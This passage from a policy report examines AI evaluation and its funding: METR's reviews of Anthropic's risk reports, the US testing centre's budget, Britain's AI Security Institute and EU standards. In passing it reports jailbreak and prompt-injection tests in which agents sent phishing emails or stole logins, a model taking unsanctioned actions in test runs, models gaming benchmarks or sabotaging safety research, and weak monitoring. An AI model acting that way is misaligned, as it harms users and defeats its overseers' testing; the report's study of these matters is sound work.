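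In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the report's internal version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

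The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

In metrological terms, METR accepted the reading of low risk but doubted the instrument that produced it. An instrument that would show "low" whether the risk was low or high provides little information, so a sensible person would rely mostly on other knowledge. Here, that knowledge was that the models could not yet do certain things, a kind of limit METR had been unable to establish when it tested Mythos 5 in June. If the next models also exceed the available tests, the best remaining argument for low risk will weaken unless someone builds harder tests.

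The problem recurred in METR's other 2026 reviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research and development. In November, with much better access to internal data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with better access, METR described much of the evidence in its accompanying assessment as open to several interpretations, including among the researchers who had seen it.

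### Standards now or research first

Supporters of early standards can point out that buyers and regulators already use AI test results and cannot wait for a perfect science. Bean and colleagues see a "pressing need for shared standards and best practices". When every developer reports results differently, a hospital cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a more favourable prompt. NIST has outlined an early standard for AI testing that would leave most technical choices open but give organisations a process for deciding what they want to know, turning that into requirements and choosing suitable methods.

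The Hefner lamp offers some historical support for starting with an imperfect standard. Its flame was imperfect, but German engineers could use it to compare lamps while physicists looked for something better. Adopting the lamp as a standard did not change its flame, but choosing an official AI benchmark can make it a worse measure, because developers train their models to do well on respected tests.

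The lack of settled measurement methods is the main reason to fund basic research first. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because most of them are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a model did well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the test. Cotra wants companies and independent investigators to publish much more evidence, from which shared standards could later develop.

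The dispute over neurons shows what harm an early mistake might have done. A government that set an interpretability standard in 2023 would have had good scientific reasons to base it on autoencoder features and to treat neurons as unreadable. Laboratories would have bought tools and trained staff to match, and the lock-in that Robertson and Swanepoel described would have made it harder to take the 2026 findings seriously.

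In an older draft on AI measurement, NIST admitted that it could never cover every application and set out to combine fundamental metrology research with tests where the need was greatest. In August 2026, it proposed a four-stage method for designing customised assessments, rather than a single official test, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. Customised tests fit each user's needs better but are harder to compare. In an earlier pilot of a scoring method that combines several kinds of data, NIST was still working out how to carry uncertainty through to the final result.

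The evidence favours standardising how tests are reported before standardising their content. An evaluator can already state the model version, the prompts and tools, the number of runs, and whether a margin of error refers to benchmark or generalized accuracy. Rules requiring these details would also apply to better tests developed later. A pass mark on a named benchmark, or a required interpretability score, would probably be obsolete before a committee had finished writing it. Governments are moving in roughly this direction, and NAAIMES (2026), the network of official AI institutes, left both the design of tests and the interpretation of results out of its guide to good practice. Reporting rules would not solve the hardest problem, which is ensuring that tests are valid, because a company could fully report an invalid test.

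### Whether better measurement speeds up AI

Some people who worry about the pace of AI development object to public funding for a different reason. Developers use benchmarks to decide which changes to keep, so a better benchmark helps them improve their models faster. The rapid early gains at TREC are a favourable example of this effect. Keller and colleagues presented faster innovation as a benefit of better measurement.

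Anthropic's treatment of METR's evidence suggests that the concern is realistic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may also have served its commercial interests, but a measurement of how much AI speeds up research would interest a competitor who wanted the same speedup.

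The leading companies already have large private collections of tests, so a public benchmark probably speeds them up less than it does smaller or foreign developers who lack such collections. The effect also depends on what is tested. A set of very hard programming tasks gives developers a target for making models more capable. A method for detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested is more useful to people deciding whether to trust the model, although developers could misuse it to train models to hide that recognition better. Publicly funded researchers can therefore reduce the risk by choosing their subjects carefully. By Cotra's argument, however, they should limit how much they keep secret, because companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what is public and need enough detail to copy the ones that work.

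## The US centre for AI testing and its budget

The US government's main centre for testing advanced AI is a small unit inside NIST. It has had three names since 2023 and lost two directors in 2026. The White House, Congress and outside experts disagree about how much money it needs, with proposals for 2027 ranging from $15 million to $100 million.

### Three names in three years

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It had no power to demand access to unreleased models, so it relied on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, and by the end of that year the institute and its British counterpart had published the results of joint tests on a model from each company. More than 200 companies, universities and other groups joined a consortium, now called the NIST AI Consortium, to help with the institute's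 guidance.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, he also shifted its mandate towards national security and foreign AI. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a long list of further tasks for it, such as recruiting leading researchers and looking for hidden vulnerabilities in Chinese models, but provided no money for them.

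By October 2026 the centre had become CAISSI, the name that appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In April the government had hired a director for the centre and fired them within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST only in May, has been acting director since then.

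### The tests of Chinese models

The centre's best-known publication is its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had surprised American developers that January. The centre's staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others with universities and other agencies. Thirteen measured performance in areas such as mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

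The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on nearly every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. One of the American models performed similarly to DeepSeek for 35% less on average, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

The differences in security were larger. The testers made plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also planted hostile instructions in material that AI agents had to read during a task. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as those running on leading American models, and in the simulation some of them sent phishing emails or stole login details. The DeepSeek models also repeated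 four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the evaluation a political attack and objected that it had found no backdoors or spyware.

Both were partly right, but about different parts of the work. The performance and hijacking tests were measurement in the ordinary sense. A company that wants an agent to read its customers' emails needs to know how easily a hostile email could take control of the agent, whatever country the model comes from. The jailbreak result also matters to that company, but less to a criminal, who can download an open model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The test of political narratives is the weakest as measurement, because somebody had to decide which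 statements were misleading, and because a test of only Chinese narratives cannot detect an American bias.

The centre's choice of what to publish supports the accusation that its work is trade policy more than its methods do. In the face recognition tests, NIST ran every developer's software under the same rules and listed all the results. The DeepSeek evaluation used American models as a reference, and the centre keeps confidential most of what it learns from American developers under its agreements. Readers can therefore find out how DeepSeek compares with a few American models, but not which American models have serious weaknesses.

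Critics can also quote the administration's own budget documents. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, reproduces NIST's reasons for wanting to expand the centre, which include America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Part of the money would go towards publishing evaluations and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". A buyer in a third country could reasonably wonder whether a centre with those aims would publish a result that favoured a Chinese model. The centre could answer that doubt by releasing the same security tests for American models, but by August 2026 it had stopped publishing such reports altogether.

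### What the White House asked for and what Congress offered

For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress as directing "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" of that to the centre. IFP puts the centre's funds for the year at about $15 million, because the centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology.

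For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $27 million for the centre. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their vulnerabilities and the threats they pose to national security, and $5 million would pay for research and publication. The increase would also support 34 new posts.

The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 54%, from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million, but that percentage overstates the damage to NIST's own research. By the House Science Committee's figures, $663 million of the cut is for one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026. Another $175 million comes from closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network that advises small manufacturers. The other cuts total about $155 million, or 15% of the original budget excluding those two items.

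A 15% cut is still large for a measurement laboratory. Within NIST's programme for emerging technologies, AI would gain $17 million, but quantum science would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million, so the programme as a whole would shrink. Studies of earlier NIST work suggest that some of those losses would be costly, and no comparable study shows that the extra AI work would make up for them.

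The House Appropriations Committee (2026) had nearly the opposite priorities. It offered NIST about $1.3 billion and kept the manufacturing network, but allowed the centre no more than $15 million. The centre would have to use some of that money to help pay for a new grant programme on AI chip security, including ways to verify a chip's location. NIST would have 180 days to write a security framework for AI systems and guidance on open-source models. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

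The Senate was much slower, and its appropriations committee did not release the report on its version until 12 November (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). The NIST total below comes from a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

| | The centre | All of NIST |
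|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | Up to $10 million | $1,847 million |
| 2027, White House request | $27 million | $854 million |
| 2027, House committee | Up to $15 million | $1,300 million |
| 2027, Senate committee | No figure in the summary | $1,100 million |

Congress has not settled the difference. Negotiations were continuing when the Stand Up for Science Foundation published *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and a stopgap law is funding the government until 11 December 2026. Such laws usually continue the previous year's rate of spending, and in November ABC News still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

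In April the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations asked the House for more money for NIST's work on AI, including interpretability and evaluation. The signatories included universities, safety groups and the software company Workday. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money, though, like Siemens in the 1880s, it has a commercial interest in the work.

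### The $84 million estimate

IFP made the most detailed estimate of what the centre's tasks would cost. It interviewed people at AI evaluation organisations, compared its staffing figures with those of similar bodies such as Britain's AISI, and priced two versions of the centre.

The limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, close to the White House request. It would run basic tests on new American and foreign models to check whether they help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, produce Chinese propaganda, or contain backdoors. It would also send a small team to international standards bodies and meet with industry twice a year.

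The fully equipped version of the centre, at $84 million, would test more models more often and help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects. It would also help set up a network through which banks, utilities and other critical services could warn each other about AI-enabled attacks.

IFP divided the work of the $84 million version into four parts:

| Work | Cost a year |
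|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |

These add up to $52 million. Managers, support staff and other costs account for the remaining $32 million.

IFP started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8, the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries, to get about $350,000 per person. It added 10% for other overheads, then another 18% of that subtotal for outside contracts and grants (10%) and computing (8%). The full cost per person is about $350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18, or $455,000. At that rate, $84 million would pay for about 185 people, $26 million for 57, and the present $10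 million for 22. The White House's request works out at about $470,000 for each new post, which suggests that IFP's unit cost is realistic.

The recent record of AI testing casts doubt on IFP's expectation that most tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would let the centre later move their builders to other work. METR ran out of sufficiently hard tasks for Mythos 5 in June 2026, and NIST has to keep replacing test questions as they become known. If tests need replacing within a year or two, the centre will have to fund test-building permanently.

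The computing budget also looks small, at about $5.7 million in the equipped version and $1.8 million in the limited one under IFP's formula. Testers may need to run an agent many times on a long task to estimate how often it fails, and IFP notes that they must experiment with tools and prompts to find a model's best performance. Developers could provide free access to their own models, but the centre would then depend on them for computing as well as for permission to test.

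IFP also calculated that the American centre would get $850 million a year if the US government spent the same share of its budget on it as Britain spends on its AI institute. This seems too high. According to ABC News, the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would put the British budget at about $80 million. Federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, so the equivalent American sum would be nearer $320 million, though IFP may have measured government spending differently. On either figure, the American centre gets a much smaller share of government spending than the British institute, but this does not prove that the British budget is the right one.

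The largest gap in the estimate is that it leaves out benefits. IFP calls $84 million "an exceptional return on investment" and compares it with the price of one F-35 fighter jet, but it estimated only what the tasks would cost. Link could ask meter makers what they would spend if NIST stopped its work. An equivalent study of the AI centre would have to identify which agencies or companies had made a different decision because of its tests, and estimate what that decision was worth.

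### Other ways to pay for the work

Even with $84 million, the centre might struggle to hire. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal pay, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. If the cap is the salary in IFP's model, those multiples come to about $390,000 for a new PhD and nearly $1 million for a senior researcher. Some researchers also own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

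FAS wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that a university or non-profit organisation runs for the government under a long-term contract. For example, the California Institute of Technology manages NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Such laboratories can hire outside civil service rules. FAS also expects the freedom to study important problems and publish the results would attract researchers frustrated by company secrecy.

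FAS said a prototype laboratory with a few dozen staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, it pointed to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, less than half of IFP's figure. At IFP's rate, $130 million would pay for about 285 people, and fewer if the laboratory tried to match industry salaries.

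A new AI laboratory would also be slow to set up. Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months. The Commerce Department announced its existing cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract to run it in September 2014. If the department gave notice of an AI laboratory in January 2027, it would probably open in the middle of 2028. By then, the models it would have to test may be very different from today's.

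FAS acknowledges that the model has risks. Critics have accused some existing centres of drifting beyond their missions, and agencies of renewing contracts without properly considering alternatives. When the Energy Department tightened its oversight, its laboratories complained of micromanagement. A sponsor must also know enough to judge the laboratory's work, so FAS recommends that CAISI oversee the new institution. The plan therefore depends on a strong CAISI and cannot replace it.

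Another proposal, the EPIC Act, would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could accept money from companies and philanthropists. Both IFP and FAS support the idea, mainly for fellowships and partnerships. FAS doubts that a foundation could sustain large-scale technical work. There would also be a conflict of interest if AI developers helped to fund the people who test their models. Siemens's gift to the Reichsanstalt raised a similar question, but the Reichsanstalt did not have to decide whether one company's product was dangerous. A foundation could lessen the problem by using developers' money only for training and shared data, not for tests of particular models.

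The administration could also find money without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of its main research account, and argues that some of the centre's work already overlaps with NIST's computing laboratory. Other agencies could pay the centre to test systems they want to buy. These payments would resemble the calibration fees that covered about two thirds of NIST's watt-hour work, and would give Congress some evidence of whether the tests are useful. IFP thinks they would not support even the limited version of the centre. That is probably true at first, since few agencies have experience buying AI evaluations.

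Interpretability research would get little support from any version of the centre. In IFP's estimate, the $3.5 million for expertise would also cover recruitment, public hackathons and several other research subjects. The AI Action Plan proposed that DARPA lead an interpretability programme with the centre and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, but IFP estimates that the limited centre could not afford to work with DARPA. The House Appropriations Committee's instructions to NIST on AI do not mention interpretability.

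That division of labour makes sense, because interpretability researchers are still developing their instruments and DARPA and NSF have long experience of funding uncertain research. But the White House also asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from $8.8 billion to $4 billion. NSF is the largest federal funder of university computer science, so a cut that deep could easily take more money from interpretability research than a small joint programme would add. The House committee would give NSF $7 billion and the Senate committee $8.8 billion.

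University researchers might gain more from a separate bill that the House Science Committee approved by 29 votes to 0 in June. It would make permanent a pilot scheme, the National AI Research Resource, that gives academics access to computing power and data. Interpretability researchers need to run models on computers they control, and few universities can afford the computers needed for the largest open models.

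### The bill to put the centre in law

On 25 June 2026 the same committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money, so the appropriations committees would still decide how much the centre received each year.

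Congress wrote the National Bureau of Standards' duties into law when it created the bureau in 1901. The AI centre's duties come from the executive branch, so Lutnick could redirect it in 2025 without a vote in Congress. A law would make such a change harder and might reassure recruits that their jobs would outlast the current administration. It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

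Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the bill's limit on how many leading technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. Obernolte conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", and hoped to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the full House.

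## The British AI Security Institute and the assurance industry

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times the budget of the American centre, but it does much the same work and has just as little legal power over AI companies. British politicians hope private firms will build an export industry on the same kind of testing.

### A research body inside a ministry

The institute originated in a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It replaced a government taskforce that had started with £100 million, and ministers promised it priority access to Isambard-AI, a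 new national supercomputer in Bristol. Industry leaders therefore contributed to its creation, as Siemens did to the Reichsanstalt's. But Siemens wanted a laboratory to solve his firm's technical problems, whereas AISI examines these companies' products for danger.

The AI Security Institute calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing leading technical people into government for less than they could earn in the private sector. The institute still depends heavily on a few individuals. Jade Leung, who helped set it up, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade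 Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

AISI answers to ministers, whereas scientists had a large say in running the early Reichsanstalt and NPL. It is not obvious which ministers are in charge of AISI. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the government merged AISI's parent ministry with the business department in July 2026. At the end of November, AISI's website still named the old ministry, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office.

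Parliament has had trouble reaching the institute too. In a September letter on the UK Parliament website, a Commons committee complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI, which took almost two months to propose a date and then chose one when MPs would be away. Working inside government gives AISI's staff quick access to ministers, but outsiders have little assurance that AISI would publish results the government disliked.

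### The budget and the extra £120 million

ABC News's comparison with the American centre implies that AISI gets roughly £60 million a year. That is more than half of what Britain spends on the National Measurement System, which funds NPL.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This would raise AISI's annual budget by about two thirds if spread over three years, or by 40% if spread over five. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the sum to $161 million, almost twice the yearly cost of the fully equipped American centre that IFP proposed.

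The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence projects, so AISI receives a little under 30% of the new security money. Of the biosecurity money, £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the public contribution. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and none go to AISI. But accepting them gives the government more to lose from a quarrel with either company over a bad test result.

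### Tests before release

In its first two years, the AI Security Institute studied more than 30 leading AI systems, on subjects such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It tests some models before release, when the developer can still fix a weakness. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that this work has identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute has also studied whether models would sabotage research on AI safety, and whether the wording of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user.

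The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an evaluation of the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI uses both separate tasks and simulated attacks in which the model has to complete a long series of steps without help. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of these simulations from beginning to end.

Finishing a simulation is a demanding measure because a model must succeed at every step. If a simulation has n steps, each with an independent chance p of success, the chance of completing it is pⁿ. With 30 steps, a model that succeeds at 90% of them would finish about 4% of the time. At 95% it would finish 21% of the time, and at 99% about 74%. A modest improvement at each step can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does, so testers should report how far a model got as well as whether it finished. The formula is only a rough guide because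 real models can retry a failed step.

Testers also need many runs to detect rare behaviour. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. If that was the true rate, a tester would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions in five runs, and about a 10% chance in ten. The incident also shows that a public tester can itself cause harm, because AISI had left the model's internet access on.

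### Free software and research grants

AISI's most widely shared product is Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. The user supplies tasks and a scoring method. Inspect gives the tasks to a model, lets it use tools such as a web browser where the test requires them, and logs what happens. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. In July 2026 AISI also released an *Engineering Playbook*, which it presented to other countries' institutes in Seoul, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

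Inspect is a clear example of infratechnology, since almost every evaluator needs software like it. Sharing that software also removes one reason two laboratories might get different scores for the same model, though it cannot fix an invalid test.

AISI also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project, announced in July 2025 with about £15 million, gives grants for work on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, including interpretability. This makes AISI a more direct source of public money for interpretability than the American centre. The project's partners include Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. This potential conflict of interest matters less for basic research than for tests of particular models, but AISI should still ensure that no partner can steer grants away from research that might embarrass it.

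Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI not to become a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and should do work that nobody else can. The argument is strongest against general grants, which Britain's research councils could manage, and weaker against grants for evaluation research, because people who test models every week know which methods are missing.

### How AISI and NPL divide the work

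NPL applies ordinary metrology to AI. Its researchers study how to state the uncertainty of machine-learning software's output, including in medicine, where a doctor needs to know how far to trust a program's reading of a scan or heart trace. In 2022 NPL, the British Standards Institution and the Alan Turing Institute launched the AI Standards Hub, which helps companies and researchers follow and contribute to documentary standards for AI.

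The division of work between NPL and AISI is sensible. NPL's methods for handling uncertainty suit narrow programs, such as those for diagnosis, while AISI deals with general-purpose models and with properties such as a tendency to deceive. AISI also needs security clearances and close relations with developers, which NPL does not need for work such as calibrating thermometers.

The new funding may blur this boundary, since HM Treasury expects AISI to develop technical standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) sets out a more limited role. The institute wants to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". That would leave the drafting to standards committees, where NPL has much more experience than AISI.

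### What the market estimates are worth

AI assurance means checking AI systems and giving others justified confidence in the results. The work includes evaluations, audits and certification. Supporters of public investment argue that AISI's expertise can make Britain a leading seller of assurance services. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls Britain a potential "global leader in exporting AI assurance".

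Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite government estimates that the assurance industry already provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They write that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 "with the right interventions". They say the industry emerged around AISI and the Bletchley summit, and name the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and Faculty AI as examples of organisations in it.

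The estimates of jobs and present value come from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, which the government published in November 2024. It counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance, but only 84 specialised in it. Most of the others sold it alongside other products or services, so the totals depend on how much of each firm's activity the paper treated as assurance. AISI was only a year old at the time and can hardly have created most of this industry. Faculty AI, for instance, was founded in 2014.

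The forecast that the industry will grow from £1 billion in 2024 to £20 billion in 2030 deserves even less weight, because it would require growth of about 65% a year for six years. The government's 2024 study had given a figure of about £6.5 billion for 2035. Reaching £20 billion even by that later date would require growth of 31% a year. The present figures imply about £80,000 of output per job, so at the same productivity a £20 billion industry would need 250,000 people, 20 times as many as now. AI tools might reduce the number of people required, but they would probably also reduce the price of a test.

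The figure looks no more realistic when compared with the world market. The highest projection that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention is $276 billion in 2030, or about £206 billion. Britain would need nearly a tenth of even that market, although most of the companies developing the most advanced models are based in the United States or China. Rapid growth is still possible, since AI companies have grown at such rates and new laws could oblige many more firms to buy tests. But the forecast assumes that government action will succeed, so it cannot be used as evidence that it will.

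A bigger assurance industry does not necessarily mean a bigger benefit, because assurance is a cost to the firms that buy it. Inspect may even reduce the industry's revenue by making tests cheaper, which would be good for the economy. A study of AISI modelled on Link's work on electricity meters would instead examine what companies would otherwise have spent on their own tools, which harmful failures they avoided, and which useful systems they adopted because of better tests.

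The Commons committee also cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure is for AI as a whole. Assurance would account only for the gains from adoption that would not have happened without it.

### Selling trust abroad

Cavanaugh and Camilleri make a more modest argument for a British advantage. They expect British assurance firms to benefit from workers who already know Inspect and from chances to work with the team that maintains it. They also think AISI can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. A buyer in Brazil might trust a British test of American and Chinese models more than a test from either country.

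TREC offers some support for the first part of this argument, but the United States had a large search industry that could use TREC's open results. Much of the demand for testing advanced models will come from American developers, which already have evaluators such as METR nearby.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that AISI help set requirements for "sovereign assurance", in which domestic firms would test AI for uses such as critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met them. This would create reliable demand at home, and a country has good reasons not to show a foreign company the weaknesses of its power grid. Yet if every country reserved such work for its own firms, British testers would lose much of the export market. Metrology institutes reduced a similar problem by recognising one another's calibrations, but they could first compare their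 results against common units.

### The debate about AISI's powers

AISI needs companies' consent to test unreleased models, so it can lose access to them. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

The Commons committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to halt a release. It noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Narayan (2026) told the committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling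 to agree how far the rules should go.

A legal right of access would help most if a company wanted to sell a model in Britain but preferred not to show it to AISI. It would be harder to enforce if the company delayed its British release, or if a foreign government forbade the company to cooperate. Turning researchers into enforcers may also lead AI companies to tell AISI less, because the same staff could punish them.

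Parliament could address this difficulty by separating measurement from regulation, as Britain does with NPL and the regulator of electricity meters. An AI regulator would have the power to demand access or stop a release, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. Companies would still know that AISI's findings could be used against them, but its researchers would not have to negotiate penalties with the people whose models they were studying.

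A law that guaranteed access only shortly before release would also come too late for some risks. The institute wrote in October that risks were emerging earlier, during the development of AI itself. A company can use a powerful model internally for months, including to help build the next one, before it offers the model to customers. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, and suggested that some might work inside the companies.

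### The directors' letter

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told Burnham on 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). It was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

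Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to a transcript from the MP Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

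That newspaper also reported the letter as saying that AI capable of improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations. The directors' judgement was more cautious than the prime minister's summary of it.

The passages Burnham read contain no probability or date, so they are expert judgement rather than measurement by a calibration laboratory's standards. The judgement about safety techniques is easier to support because AISI regularly tests safeguards. The forecast about the pace of AI development depends more on what companies know about their own research, and METR found such evidence hard to interpret even with access to internal data.

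The letter is still unusually clear evidence of a testing institute's influence. Burnham used it to argue for international rules on AI and announced a Cabinet committee on AI the same day. But he also cited conversations with AI executives and a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. The letter may therefore have changed how urgently he made his case more than what he argued for.

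Burnham's response gave AISI more work but no new legal powers. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered its help to AI companies and other governments, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If many accept, the institute will have to choose between testing the newest models thoroughly and helping others test theirs. The case for protecting its work on the newest models is strong, because private firms can take over routine assurance, but few have AISI's access to unreleased models or its ties to the security services.

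## AI measurement in the European Union and China

The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model to test it, and can fine a developer that refuses. Britain's AI Security Institute lacks these powers. In China, companies must test a chatbot for safety before they offer it to the public. The EU and China therefore create demand for AI measurement by law, whereas the early electrical laboratories served firms that already wanted better measurements.

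### Legal duties without agreed measures

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act does not specify that level or how to measure it, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks with the help of metrology bodies. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for systemic risks, such as enabling large cyberattacks, and reduce the risks they find.

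The EU relies on harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. These are documentary standards that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC. Following them is voluntary, but authorities presume that a company that follows them meets the matching legal requirements. Other companies have to show in some other way that they comply.

The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then by August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. They published the first standard in October 2026 and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. The first standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and checks its work. Those still in development include the standards closest to metrology, such as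 those on accuracy.

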